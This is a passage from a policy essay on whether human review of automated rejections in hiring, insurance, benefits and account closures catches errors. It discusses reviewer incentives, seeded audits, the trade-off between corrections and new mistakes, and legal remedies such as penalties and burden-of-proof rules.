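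A reviewer's independence depends partly on pay and partly on procedure. A reviewer who earns a bonus for keeping costs down has a reason to agree with a denial. One who sees the system's score first may look for evidence that supports it, so gatekeepers could ask reviewers to record their own judgement before showing them the score.

Finally, the gatekeeper has to use what its reviewers find. Suppose a reviewer discovers that the software treats parental leave as unemployment and reverses one applicant's rejection. Other applicants rejected for the same reason stay rejected unless the employer corrects the rule and searches for similar cases. Citron argues that a software error has to be found only once, but this is true only if someone reports it.

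California's privacy regulations include some of these conditions. A person's involvement counts only if they know how to interpret the software's output, consider it alongside other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The regulations don't set a minimum review time or require anyone to look for similar mistakes.

A high rate of agreement between reviewers and the software doesn't prove that human review works. If reviewers confirm 98% of rejections, the software may be excellent or the reviewers may not be reading the files. A company could find out by secretly adding 50 rejections that it knows are wrong. Catching 45 of them would make the high agreement rate reassuring, while catching only three would mean that reviewers are signing off on files with very little review.

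### When human review makes things worse

The strongest evidence against more human discretion comes from *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), in which Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. People hired with the test stayed about 15% longer. Managers who more often overruled its recommendations hired people who left sooner. Staying longer doesn't necessarily mean working better, but the results suggest that many managers were acting on mistaken hunches or prejudice rather than useful knowledge the test lacked.

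Whether review helps also depends on how many errors there are to find. Suppose reviewers correct 60% of wrongful rejections but also let through 5% of the people the software was right to reject, and each review costs $10. For every 1,000 rejections:

| Wrongful rejections | Corrected | New mistakes | Cost per correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 40 | $83 |
| 20 | 12 | 49 | $833 |

The same reviewers correct many more mistakes than they introduce when the software is poor, but introduce four for every one they correct when it is good. This is a reason to focus review on cases where the person objects or the score is close to the threshold, since these probably contain more errors. But many people with good grounds to object never do, as with Medicare denials.

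The staff time needed for human review is a weaker objection in ordinary hiring than it may seem. Workday's customers received about 13 applications for each job offer in 2024, so spending five minutes on each would take a little over an hour per offer. A post that attracts 400 applications would take about 33 hours, and applicants would wait longer for an answer. Delay is worse when it holds up an insurance payment or medical care, but insurers could approve straightforward requests automatically and have people review only the proposed refusals.

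### Audits, penalties and a duty to prove the case

Audits can find patterns that no individual appeal would reveal. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, recommend more impact assessments, along with rules that cover unintentional harm. These measures are similar to those Colorado gave up. New York's experience suggests that an audit law needs a regulator that can identify the companies the law covers and test their figures. An audit helps people already rejected only if it leads the gatekeeper to reopen their cases.

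Penalties for wrongful rejections would change how a gatekeeper makes its initial decision. In the first section's example, a website that had to pay the owner's loss of 300 would raise its threshold from 5% to 76%, without anyone telling it how to design its software. But if only one in ten wrongly locked accounts were discovered, the payment would have to be 3,000 to have the same effect. A company facing payments that large would have more reason to fight every appeal. It might also let through accounts that harm other users, unless the law made it pay for that harm too.

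A legislator could instead make the gatekeeper prove its case. The GDPR already requires organisations to be able to show that they handle personal data lawfully, and Uber lost in Amsterdam because it lacked such proof. If a gatekeeper closes an account or stops a benefit, the law could require it to produce its evidence within a fixed time or restore the account or benefit. Some fraudsters would win because a company had lost a file or missed a deadline. Allowing a short suspension while the company gathers its evidence would limit that risk, as long as the company can't keep renewing it.

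This works less well for hiring, because an employer with 400 applicants for one job can't prove that each of the 399 it rejected would have been worse. But the law can make the employer justify the test it used. Under Title VII, once an applicant shows that a hiring practice disadvantages a group defined by race or sex, the employer must prove that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. To show the disadvantage, the applicant first has to obtain the group's results. A law could remove that step by requiring employers to publish selection rates and evidence that the software predicts good work before they use it to reject anyone.
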